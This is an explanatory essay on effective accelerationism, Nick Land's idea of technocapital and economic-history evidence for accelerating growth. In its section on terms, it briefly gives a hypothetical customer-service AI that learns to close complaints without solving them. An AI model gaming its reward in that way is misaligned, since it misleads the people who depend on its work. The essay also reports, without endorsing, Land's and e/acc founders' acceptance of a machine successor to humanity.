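# The techno-capital machine in effective accelerationism

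## What is effective accelerationism, and what does it claim about markets and technology?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want people to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), as fast as possible through open competition. They see markets and technology as a single process, called technocapital, in which profits fund invention and invention creates new ways to profit. They believe that this process produces better outcomes than any planner could, and that people should speed it up rather than try to steer it.

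### Origins and opponents

The movement's first announcement came in May 2022 from a pseudonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. The account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google. He later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In a 2026 interview on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, Verdon said he chose the name so that curious readers would connect him with Amazon rather than his employer. He met his main collaborator, who writes as bayeslord, in audio discussions on Twitter. Two months after the announcement, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's thinking in a list of short points, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Verdon was then about to found Extropic, a company that designs energy-efficient AI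 chips. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023, and he has since argued for e/acc under his own name, in interviews such as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

By then, the much better-known venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had taken up the cause. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) describes markets and innovation as a "techno-capital machine", a phrase it credits to the British philosopher Nick Land, and lists Beff Jezos and Bayeslord first among its "patron saints". Mother Jones pointed out that Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, so he has money at stake. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses the philosophy as a thin veneer over what the industry wanted anyway. Such interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

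E/acc defined itself from the start in opposition to AI safety, a field whose researchers and campaigners study how advanced AI might cause great harm, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the gravest risks. The name "e/acc" is a jab at effective altruism. The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including Elon Musk. By 2026 Verdon was praising Musk for preaching "straight up e/acc gospel". E/acc's supporters call people who want such a pause "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die", which Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological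 Authoritarianism With A Smile* attacks for presenting one path as inevitable.

The slogans make the two sides look further apart than they are. Bayeslord has insisted that e/acc does not oppose work on making AI reliable, and The New Atlantis reports that both founders support efforts to align AI with human welfare. Verdon said on Hsu's podcast that he deliberately took the opposite extreme from the prevailing position because Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes and nobody read careful tweets. His longer statements are therefore a better guide to what he thinks. They show that he believes the greatest danger from AI is a large gap in capability between one company or country and everyone else, and that a regime strict enough to stop AI development would create that gap. For this reason, he supports open-source AI, which anyone can download and run.

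### The central claim, with chips as the example

An invented example from the chip industry shows how the process is supposed to work. Chip makers sell 10 million AI chips a year at $1,000 each. Each chip costs $600 to make, so their total profit is $4 billion. Then a new manufacturing process lowers the cost to $450, and competition drives the price down to $800. Hospitals and small firms that had gone without the chips now buy them, sales rise to 15 million, and profit rises to $5.25 billion. The makers spend part of the increase on research, which produces a better and cheaper chip, and the cycle starts again. Andreessen describes the whole economy in roughly this way. In his account, falling prices leave people with money to spend, their spending creates demand, and entrepreneurs invent new goods to meet it.

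The example works only because buyers respond strongly to the lower price. If sales had risen to only 11 million, profit would have fallen to $3.85 billion, and the makers would have had less to spend on research. Buyers could still have spent the money they saved elsewhere, so the growth might have continued in another industry, but it would not necessarily have led to better chips.

It also depends on competition. A single seller with the new process could have kept the price at $1,000, sold the same 10 million chips and earned $5.5 billion, which is more than the competing makers earn together at the lower price. Competition passes the gain on to buyers, which helps to explain why Andreessen lists monopolies and cartels among his enemies and why Verdon says he wants Musk to have competitors.

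The argument is about search as well as cheaper chips. Nobody knows in advance which chip design will prove best, and the cheapest way to find out may be to let many firms try. Most firms refine designs that already sell, but Verdon's company is trying to build a much stranger chip, which computes using the physics of heat and randomness. He told Hsu that somebody has to try it, whether or not it succeeds. Customers pay for the designs that help them, and investors abandon the rest. On this view, a central office would back the few designs its experts already understood. In Verdon's terms, borrowed from computer science, it would exploit known options and stop exploring new ones.

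E/acc's supporters conclude from the loop and the search that people should let the process run and help it run faster. The chip example isn't enough to support that conclusion. More and cheaper chips are good for people if the profitable uses are also the ones people need, and a process can be very good at finding profitable designs while doing harm that no buyer or seller pays for. Beff Jezos and bayeslord also justify acceleration by arguing from thermodynamics that physics itself favours civilizations that capture and use more energy.

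### Terms that both sides use

An optimization process is anything that reliably pushes the world towards states that score high on some measure, whether or not it has a mind. Natural selection is the standard example. Polar bears evolved white coats without a designer because paler bears caught more seals and left more cubs. Competition between chip makers is another example, with profit as the measure. When Beff Jezos and bayeslord call capitalism "a form of intelligence", they mean roughly that competition moves resources towards whatever uses them well, without anyone having to understand the whole system.

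Feedback occurs when the effects of a change act back on the change itself. Positive feedback enlarges the change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the hum grows into a shriek. Negative feedback shrinks it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Neither term implies praise or blame. In the chip industry, profit that pays for research is positive feedback. When high prices lead every chipmaker to build a new factory, the resulting glut lowers prices and construction stops, which is negative feedback. Positive feedback does not always produce unlimited growth. If each round of growth sets off another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first round. Andreessen's claim that the upward spiral never ends therefore requires both a feedback loop and rounds of growth that do not shrink.

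An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price. If a chip plant discharges solvent into a river, fishermen downstream bear a cost that the plant and its customers don't pay, so the market produces more chips than it would if their price included that cost. Benefits can spill over too. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates. Much of the rest reaches customers through lower prices, which is not an externality, but some goes to people who copy or build on the idea without paying for it. These spillovers are a reason to think a free market produces too little invention.

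AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. For example, if a company rewards a customer-service system only for closing complaints, the system may learn to close them without solving them. An aligned system would solve them. Verdon accepts this aim but wants people to adapt to machines too. He told Hsu that he is interested in how human culture might come to accommodate the survival of machines, which few people in AI safety would consider part of alignment.

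Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Superintelligence in the ordinary sense does not require feelings or unlimited power, though critics sometimes define the word more grandly. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, writes of "inorganic, sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", a description that suits her purpose of attacking the AI industry's sales pitch.

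### Three kinds of steering

Steering is deliberate collective influence on technology, usually through government. It takes at least three forms, though e/acc's supporters tend to treat them all as "top-down control". The chip industry again illustrates the differences.

Planning output means an authority decides what producers make. For example, a ministry would set the number of chips for the year, choose the designs and divide the chips among hospitals, universities and the army. Soviet planners tried to run a whole economy this way.

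General rules leave those decisions to firms but change the conditions under which they make them. A liability law makes a chip maker pay when its product starts a fire. A disclosure law requires an AI company to publish its safety test results, and a pollution tax charges a plant for each tonne of solvent it puts in the river.

Changing the pace of a technology means speeding it up or delaying it, as the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have done. Changing its direction means favouring one branch over another, for example by subsidising chips that use less electricity.

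One measure can belong under two of these headings. A tax on electricity, for example, is a general rule that also encourages designers to make efficient chips. The distinction still matters because each kind of steering requires different knowledge. A planner of output has to know what every buyer would do with a chip and what every factory could save by making it differently. Andreessen rests his case against planning on the knowledge problem, the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that such facts are scattered among millions of people and nobody can gather them in one place. An official who sets a solvent tax needs only an estimate of the damage that a tonne of solvent does. Each plant then decides whether to filter, recycle or pay, using facts that only its engineers have. A government that considers a pause has to judge whether the reduction in danger would outweigh the lost benefits.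 It may well judge badly, but not because it lacks the chip makers' order books. An argument can therefore refute the planning of output completely without refuting general rules or changes of pace.

The founding texts do not separate regulating technology from centrally controlling it. Beff Jezos and bayeslord give "changes in regulations" as their example of top-down intervention, then object that no controller can observe or model a chaotic system well enough to control it. Andreessen names central planning as an enemy and, in the same part of the manifesto, treats "risk management" and "trust and safety" as names for a long campaign against technology. Yet he favours some steering himself. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", which is a change of pace, and he says that President Nixon was right in 1973 to call for 1,000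 nuclear power plants by the year 2000. A defender could reply that clearing obstacles is different from directing an industry. Most of what Andreessen asks for is clearing obstacles, but a national target for reactors is hard to describe that way.

E/acc's supporters also have arguments against rules and pauses that don't depend on the claim that planning fails. Beff Jezos and bayeslord warn that over-regulation reduces the variety of things people try. The strength of this argument depends on the rule, since a requirement to publish test results prevents far fewer experiments than a ban does. Andreessen argues that slower AI development means deaths that faster development would have prevented, which is a claim about medicine and accidents as much as about markets. Verdon's main argument is political. He told Hsu that enforcing a pause would require some authority to police computing power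 worldwide, and that an office with that much power would attract the people least fit to hold it.

Verdon has also moved partway towards accepting the distinction. In the same interview, he said he used to want pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is necessary. He reasoned that because so little information reaches the top of a society, only a little control should flow back down. He offered the US Federal Reserve as a model because it makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. This reasoning supports having a few general rules, and he allowed that AI might one day have some. For now he wants none, because he thinks nobody yet understands how the technology will work and every current proposal has the wrong scope.

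## What do the founding texts mean by technocapital?

E/acc's supporters took the idea of technocapital from Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later became a leading writer of neo-reaction, an online movement hostile to democracy. Land, e/acc's founders Beff Jezos and bayeslord, and Andreessen all regard markets and technology as one self-reinforcing process, but they disagree about its purpose. Land thinks it has no purpose except its own growth. Jezos and bayeslord think it builds up civilization, whose members need not be human, while Andreessen thinks it serves people.

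### Land's runaway circuit

Land was already writing of a "planetary technocapital singularity" in 1993, according to Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*. His *Meltdown*, a 1994 talk at Warwick, opens with the Earth being captured by this singularity. He says Renaissance rationality and ocean navigation combined with a growing trade in commodities. Technology and commerce then accelerated each other and social order began to crumble, until markets started to "learn to manufacture intelligence".

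Most of the talk is dense cyberpunk jargon, but one line follows a mathematical pattern. Land lists the thresholds of the process as 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap between these dates is half as long as the one before, shrinking from 256 years to one. If the halving continued, the next gaps would be six months, then three months, and so on, with infinitely many thresholds before 2012. That would make 2012 a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. Land offers no measurements to support the dates, and history did not end in 2012. The series is more useful as an illustration of the acceleration he had in mind than as a forecast, though he did make forecasts. Compact quotes him telling The Guardian in 1995 that "a really big upheaval" would come in 1996.

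The jargon also describes an ordinary economic mechanism. Firms count human work as a wage cost, so they keep looking for machines that will do the same work for less. Investors gain from this only while they maximize profit, so they do not control the process either. Land concludes that capital has human features only because it is still underdeveloped, and that man is "a problem, drag". He calls capital "machinic", which he defines as "non-instrumental", so a machine in his sense is not a tool and has no user.

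Land gave the idea a basis in economic theory twenty years later. His *Teleoplexy* (2014) borrows from Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, an Austrian economist who argued that production yields more as it becomes more roundabout, with people making tools first and consuming later. Suppose a woman digs up four baskets of potatoes a day with her hands and eats three. After 30 days she has saved 30 baskets, enough to live on for ten days while she makes a spade. With the spade she digs up 12 baskets a day and saves nine. A plough takes 30 days to build, so she needs 90 baskets, which she can now save in ten days. The plough takes three times as long to make as the spade, but she saves enough for it in a third of the time.

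Her saving and her toolmaking are two sides of the same activity. Land therefore treats technology and economics as only formally distinct once growth has taken off, and calls the combined process "techonomic". He uses "acceleration" to mean the way capital builds up over time, as in the shrinking wait between the spade and the plough.

The woman with the spade still wants to eat better, but Land's process has no such goal. Competition explains the difference. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê argued to Land that producers who spend their profits on their own pleasures lose out to producers who spend them on better equipment. All producers therefore have to reinvest most of what they earn, and better equipment, which began as a means, becomes the goal. Land mostly agreed, but added that politics often diverts the profits before anyone can reinvest them.

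Land's plainest definition of technocapital comes from his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, which describes a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other without limit. Land writes that this circuit "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

In the same essay he says the advice to speed up the circuit came from the political left. Karl Marx said in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the revolution. The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked in 1972 whether the revolutionary path might lead further into the market rather than out of it. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to revive this left-wing version by separating technological acceleration from capitalism.

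Land replies that they cannot succeed, because anything able to keep accelerating society is capital "by essence". This settles the dispute by definition, but it also makes the theory impossible to test, since a process that stopped accelerating would no longer count as capital. For technocapital to be a claim about the world, people must be able to recognize it in some other way, such as by checking whether profits fund research and whether that research raises profits.

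### The first e/acc texts

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord refer readers to "the original post by Swarthy", another pseudonymous writer. Studio Dirt describes an early e/acc text, probably this post. Its author calls the universe an optimization process that creates ever-expanding life, and expects market forces and technology to evolve beyond human comprehension. These views are close to Land's, but the author also asks people to build systems of stewardship so that human consciousness, and any consciousness that follows it, will survive. Stewardship sounds much like steering, and the word "stewardship" appears in neither the *Notes* nor Andreessen's manifesto.

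Beff Jezos and bayeslord credit Land with seeing capitalism as a form of intelligence, but their own argument starts from physics. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter supplied with outside energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. They treat life as a result of this tendency, evolution as a special case of it and intelligence as a faster version. In their account, many intelligent agents can together form a "meta-organism", such as a company or a state, and all the meta-organisms together form civilization. They locate capitalism's intelligence in the competition among meta-organisms for resources.

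Their case for competition relies on a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose two chip makers start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other does not grow. Average growth, weighted by size, starts at 5% and rises as the growing firm takes over more of the industry. At first it rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is the variance of the two growth rates (0.05 squared, or 0.0025). If both firms grew at 5%, the variance would be zero and the average would stay at 5%.

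The theorem also explains why Beff Jezos and bayeslord are so keen on experiments. Once the faster firm makes up nearly the whole industry, hardly any variance remains, and improvement stops until somebody tries something new. They would like to extend the principle to government, with many small "network states" competing for members and money. But fitness here means only growth, so a firm that grew by selling something harmful would raise the average just as well.

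The word "technocapital" appears only once in the *Notes*, in the sentence that comes closest to defining the movement. The founders write that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and hastening its limit, the technocapital singularity. Unlike Land, they give this process a purpose larger than itself, which they draw from their reading of thermodynamics and call the "will of the universe".

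One reader objected beneath the post with a story about a doctor who agrees he could treat a woman's cancer but declines because nature intends her body to decay and feed other living things. As the story shows, even if physics favours an outcome, it does not follow that the outcome is good or that anyone should help bring it about.

The founders do not promise that people will share in the result. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and Beff Jezos counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who expect consciousness to move into machines to spread to the stars. The founders believe something of value would still survive, because unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones, but they do not explain why. If they are wrong, the process could end in a very capable civilization in which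 nothing is conscious.

### Andreessen's reversal

In October 2023, Andreessen described the same process but reversed its purpose, writing of the techno-capital machine, "It serves us." Land had called mankind the host and not the master, but Andreessen insists that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". He does not mention that Land disagrees. Andreessen may not have misunderstood Land, since a reader can accept Land's description of the process and reject his view of where it leads. But anyone who learned of Land only from the manifesto would think he was optimistic about humanity's prospects.

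Andreessen is optimistic because he expects people to benefit as customers and workers. He argues that buyers and sellers trade only when both expect to gain, and that every fall in prices works like a pay rise for the people who buy the goods. He also argues that wages follow productivity, which technology increases, and says the world had more jobs at higher wages in 2019 than ever before. These last two arguments depend on employers continuing to need workers, and much of his disagreement with Land is about whether they will. Land expects firms to keep cutting their wage bills until people no longer matter to production, while Andreessen expects human wants, which he considers infinite, to keep creating new work.

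It is doubtful that Land ever used the phrase "techno-capital machine", which Andreessen credits to him. It does not appear in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, and the opening of *Meltdown* has "technocapital singularity" and, a sentence later, "machine runaway". Land came close when he told Lê about profits returning to "the capitalist machine". The exact phrase may appear elsewhere, since he has written a great deal, much of it on blogs. Other writers now use it to describe his ideas. Lê, who has published a book on Land, does so in *The no-human future* (2026), where he calls Land's original thought an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction" and argues that e/acc's version gets accelerationism wrong.

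In everyday English, a machine has an owner and a use, so "it serves us" sounds natural when Andreessen says it of the techno-capital machine. This makes it easy to miss that he has reversed Land, who used "machinic" to mean the opposite.

### What Land says now

Land often discusses acceleration in his 2025 and 2026 interviews, but he does not discuss e/acc by name. He told Compact that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the technology industry and was not in regular contact with anyone there. His other remarks offer little support for e/acc's optimism. He told Sobchak, "The acceleration isn't progress", and added that nobody can command the process, though people can move with it (*In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, 2025).

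Early in 2026 Land spoke in San Francisco to an admiring audience that included employees of several AI companies. The New Yorker's account of the evening, *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026, republished by Kritik Bakış), describes how the musician Grimes asked him whether machines could be made to serve human ends or whether AI would "simply eat the universe". Land predicted that AI would persuade her to find a universe eaten by technology more beautiful.

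Land does not regard this as a bad ending. Matt Southey, an editor at an AI safety organization who wrote his doctoral dissertation on Land, told Hsu that Land expects greater intelligence to bring higher values with it, so that a superintelligence would be a worthy successor. Few people in AI safety share that expectation, and Southey sees good reasons to think that a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal. Unlike Land, he said, e/acc's supporters want the loop to run "for the benefit of humans".

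Land would probably welcome their help anyway. Speaking to Lê about Marxists who want to accelerate capitalism because they expect it to end in communism, he said "I'm your brother", and that it did not matter to him if they were wrong about the outcome. He did not mention e/acc, but the same reasoning would apply to people who expect the process to end in abundance for everyone.

### The argument in five claims

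Put together, the founding texts contain an argument with five claims, and no author among them holds all five in the same sense.

1. Markets and technology form a self-reinforcing loop. All the authors believe this. Land describes commerce and industry driving each other, and Andreessen describes falling prices that free money for new goods. For Beff Jezos and bayeslord, a civilization that captures more energy can grow, and can then capture more again.

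2. The loop uses knowledge that no planner has. Andreessen takes this claim from Hayek. Beff Jezos and bayeslord go further and say that even a state that could observe everything would fail, because its officials would still have to reason with models simple enough for humans to understand. Land told Lê that he admires Hayek's instinct for spontaneous order, but his own theory depends much more on feedback than on scattered knowledge.

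3. Competition selects better technologies. Andreessen writes that "the best and most productive ideas win". Beff Jezos and bayeslord agree, if better means more useful to the growth of civilization. Land accepts that competition selects but has no use for the word "better". In *Meltdown* he compares the process to an infection and names "viral efficiency" as the final test.

4. The result serves people. Only Andreessen asserts this without reservation. Beff Jezos and bayeslord promise a greater civilization, possibly of machines, and Land thinks that history has a destination which is not for humans.

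5. Steering is therefore futile or harmful. Andreessen stresses the harm, above all the lives that slower progress would cost. Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that accurate control is practically impossible and that attempts at it make a society less adaptable. Land's reason is time. Deliberation is slow, he argues, and the process leaves less and less room for it, so that events overtake any institution that tries to decide. Yet he admitted to Lê that politics has often contained capitalism, that China was once "stupendously good" at preventing it, and that anyone certain of its victory is "in some sense deluded".

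Land believes in the loop, distrusts planners and expects competition to pick the winners, yet he foresees a future without human beings. Those beliefs therefore do not imply that the process will serve people, and Andreessen needs separate evidence that it will. Without that evidence, his case against steering is much weaker, because people have good reason to try to control a powerful process that is indifferent to their welfare.

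## Does economic history show a self-reinforcing growth loop?

E/acc's founding texts all assume that technology and markets feed each other, but offer little evidence. Andreessen relies on the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose Law of Accelerating Returns holds that technological advances "tend to feed on themselves" and so come faster and faster. Economists have tested similar ideas against estimates of population and output that go back thousands of years, sometimes more than a million.

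The manifesto promises a growth loop that accelerates, meaning that the economy's annual percentage growth rises and its doublings come closer together. A loop can also persist without accelerating, in which case the economy grows by roughly the same percentage every year and doubles at regular intervals.

### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that any evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. He adds a second loop: as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself increases. He also argues that any single method eventually reaches its limits. He predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019, and expected another way of computing to take over.

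Ray Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. This estimate can't be checked because there is no unit for measuring progress. His evidence on computers is firmer. He compared the computing speed that $1,000 would buy across 49 machines from the 20th century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

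For technology as a whole, Kurzweil relied on a chart of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, in which the gaps shrink over time. The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years short of the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line and found it implied that major inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a chart with a logarithmic time axis, and that this one showed only that change had accelerated in the past.

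Ray Kurzweil's evidence for accelerating progress is doubtful. In "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker argues that recent history looks crowded with milestones because people remember more of it. Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, none of which fit the pattern, and most of its biological milestones are steps towards human beings. Kurzweil found the same trend in lists from fifteen other sources, but their compilers were also looking back from the present and could easily share the bias.

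Kevin Kelly made a mathematical objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so Benjamin Franklin could have drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800 and concluded that the great leap was happening then. In his 2006 *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil said that by "singularity" he meant something like the edge of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, rather than a point of infinity. That answers Kelly, but it also means the curve can't be used to date the singularity. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so only growth faster than exponential can point to a particular date.

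### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined two older ideas to show how such growth could come about. Thomas Malthus had argued that population expands until people have only enough to live on, so technology limits how many people the land can feed. Later economists argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. An invention also takes the same effort to discover however many people use it.

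In Kremer's model, A is the level of technology and p is population. Total output is A·p^α, where α is less than one because land is fixed and each additional farmer adds less than the one before. Population adjusts until output per person, A·p^(α−1), equals the subsistence level. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports a population larger by 1/(1−α) percent, which is 3% if α is two-thirds. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves at a percentage rate of g·p, where g is inventiveness per person. Combining the two relationships gives

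dp/dt = k·p², where k = g/(1−α).

Dividing both sides by p shows that the growth rate is k·p, so it rises in proportion to population. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

Suppose 100 million people take 1,000 years to become 200 million. Twice as many people now have ideas, so the next doubling takes 500 years, and the following ones take 250, 125 and so on. All the doublings together take 2,000 years, so the population would exceed any finite number before then. At a constant growth rate, doubling every 1,000 years, it would reach only 400 million in that time. The intervals between the dates Land listed in *Meltdown* shrink in the same way, but Kremer's model gives a reason for it.

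Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population since one million BC. Population growth was below 0.001% a year before farming, about 0.04% between 10,000 BC and AD 1, about 0.07% from then until 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. Each additional billion people was associated with roughly half a percentage point more annual growth. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight, which kept the modern figures from dominating.

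Kremer also compared regions that had no contact before 1500. Those with more land, and therefore more people to begin with, developed technology faster. This test does not depend on guesses about growth in the Stone Age, though there were few regions to compare and they differed in many ways besides size. The model does not predict that populous countries will be rich, because ideas spread between countries. His example is Belgium, which has the skills and institutions to use technology invented elsewhere.

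### Infinity on 13 November 2026

Kremer's work built on a famous joke. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The engineers reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. They fitted this curve, in which N is the number of people and t is the date:

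N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates were typically within about 7% of the formula. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N approaches infinity. That decimal corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, and the engineers gave a margin of error of five and a half years. They said that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and that their readers' great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

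The curve remained fairly accurate for another three decades. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the true figure was 5.3 billion, and the mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still above the curve in 1994. But the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and it had halved by 2020, when David Roodman wrote *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The formula gives almost 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the real number. On the predicted doomsday, November 13, 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

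Population stopped following the curve because of the demographic transition. As a country develops, better food, sanitation and medicine reduce deaths, and its population grows quickly. Later, parents choose to have fewer children and growth slows. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat", some combination of laws and taxes that would hold families to just over two children, and expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Birth rates fell mostly without one, except in China and a few other countries with coercive policies.

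Kremer's fuller model allows for this. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so when ideas arrive quickly enough, incomes rise above subsistence. Once people are rich enough, further increases in income lower the birth rate. Ideas still raise output, but the extra output no longer leads to a larger population that could produce more of them.

The transition counts against part of Andreessen's spiral. He follows the economist Julian Simon in arguing that abundance leads to more people, who produce more ideas and more abundance, and he thinks the earth could easily hold 50 billion people. But he also observes that developed societies, which have the most abundance, are losing population all over the world.

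### One curve or a few jumps?

World output kept rising quickly as birth rates fell, so it might still follow a hyperbolic curve. Roodman, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tested this on estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends in 2019 at $74 trillion. He included random shocks in his model, so that a plague or a lucky invention could alter the later path of output. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median path reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

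Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, but he does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, the explosion in the model turned into a collapse. The model also fits some periods badly. Using only data up to 1700, he simulated growth to 1820 and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and it has been surprisingly low since 1990.

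Such misses would make sense if growth had come in separate jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes history this way. In the 2000 revision, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BC. Under industry, it would double every 6.3 years once a slow changeover was complete. Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. His curve fits better partly because it has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola needs only two or three.

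Hanson suggested that another jump might come within a century. If it resembled the earlier ones, output would double about every two weeks. Two past jumps are very little to base a forecast on, and the economy has not sped up as his model of industry implied. He put the doubling time around 2000 at roughly 15 years, but by Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data behind the hyperbolic account are too poor to distinguish smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Kremer took most of his figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't pulled their numbers out of the sky and then added, "Well, not often." Estimates of world output before 1800 provide little independent evidence, because scholars derive them largely from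 population estimates.

Even taken at face value, the figures are uneven. In Kremer's table, population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, when there were 50 to 150 million people. Between AD 200 and 600, the population was nearly 200 million but grew by only about 0.01% a year. Kremer can reasonably answer that wars and plagues disturb any trend and that the trend is clear over longer periods. That answer supports the claim that growth sped up, which hardly anyone disputes, better than it supports a particular curve.

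Roodman, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, but output can reach infinity in finite time even if the growth rate rises more slowly than that. Roodman estimates that it rises with output to the power of 0.55. Each doubling then takes about a third less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 1,000 years, output would reach infinity after about 3,150 years, instead of 2,000 in Kremer's model. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't make the ancient figures more reliable. Holden Karnofsky thinks the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, but he also calls the fit "ambiguous" in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

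The dispute matters because separate jumps may have had separate causes. If farming depended on a change of climate and industry on cheap coal, two accelerations would not be evidence of a general loop. But Hanson points out that the chance of discovering a faster way to grow may rise with the size of the economy. In that case a loop would exist but its effects would appear only occasionally, and we could not tell from the surviving figures whether there was one.

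### Are ideas getting harder to find?

More recent evidence comes from research itself. The economist Charles Jones proposed a way of describing how research adds to technology that Kremer also considered. Its usual form is

dA/dt = θ·L^λ·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount added each year, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. If it is lower, output less than doubles because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if people have already found the easy ones.

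The growth rate of technology is therefore θ·L^λ divided by A^(1−φ). If φ is 1, as Kremer's simple model assumes, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate, and a rising number makes the growth rate rise. If φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises even with a fixed number of researchers. Jones thought a value below 1 more plausible, because productivity growth had been steady or falling since the Second World War, while the simple model predicted that it would rise.

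With φ below 1, steady growth requires more and more researchers. If their number rises by n percent a year, technology's growth rate settles at λn/(1−φ) percent. For example, if λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. If their number stops rising, technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year, so Andreessen's spiral could continue upward forever while its growth rate fell toward zero.

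*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measured how much research it takes to sustain steady progress. Becker reports its findings on chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold, doubling roughly every two years, while research effort rose 18-fold. A given amount of research therefore produced one-eighteenth as much percentage growth at the end as at the beginning, so research productivity halved about every ten years.

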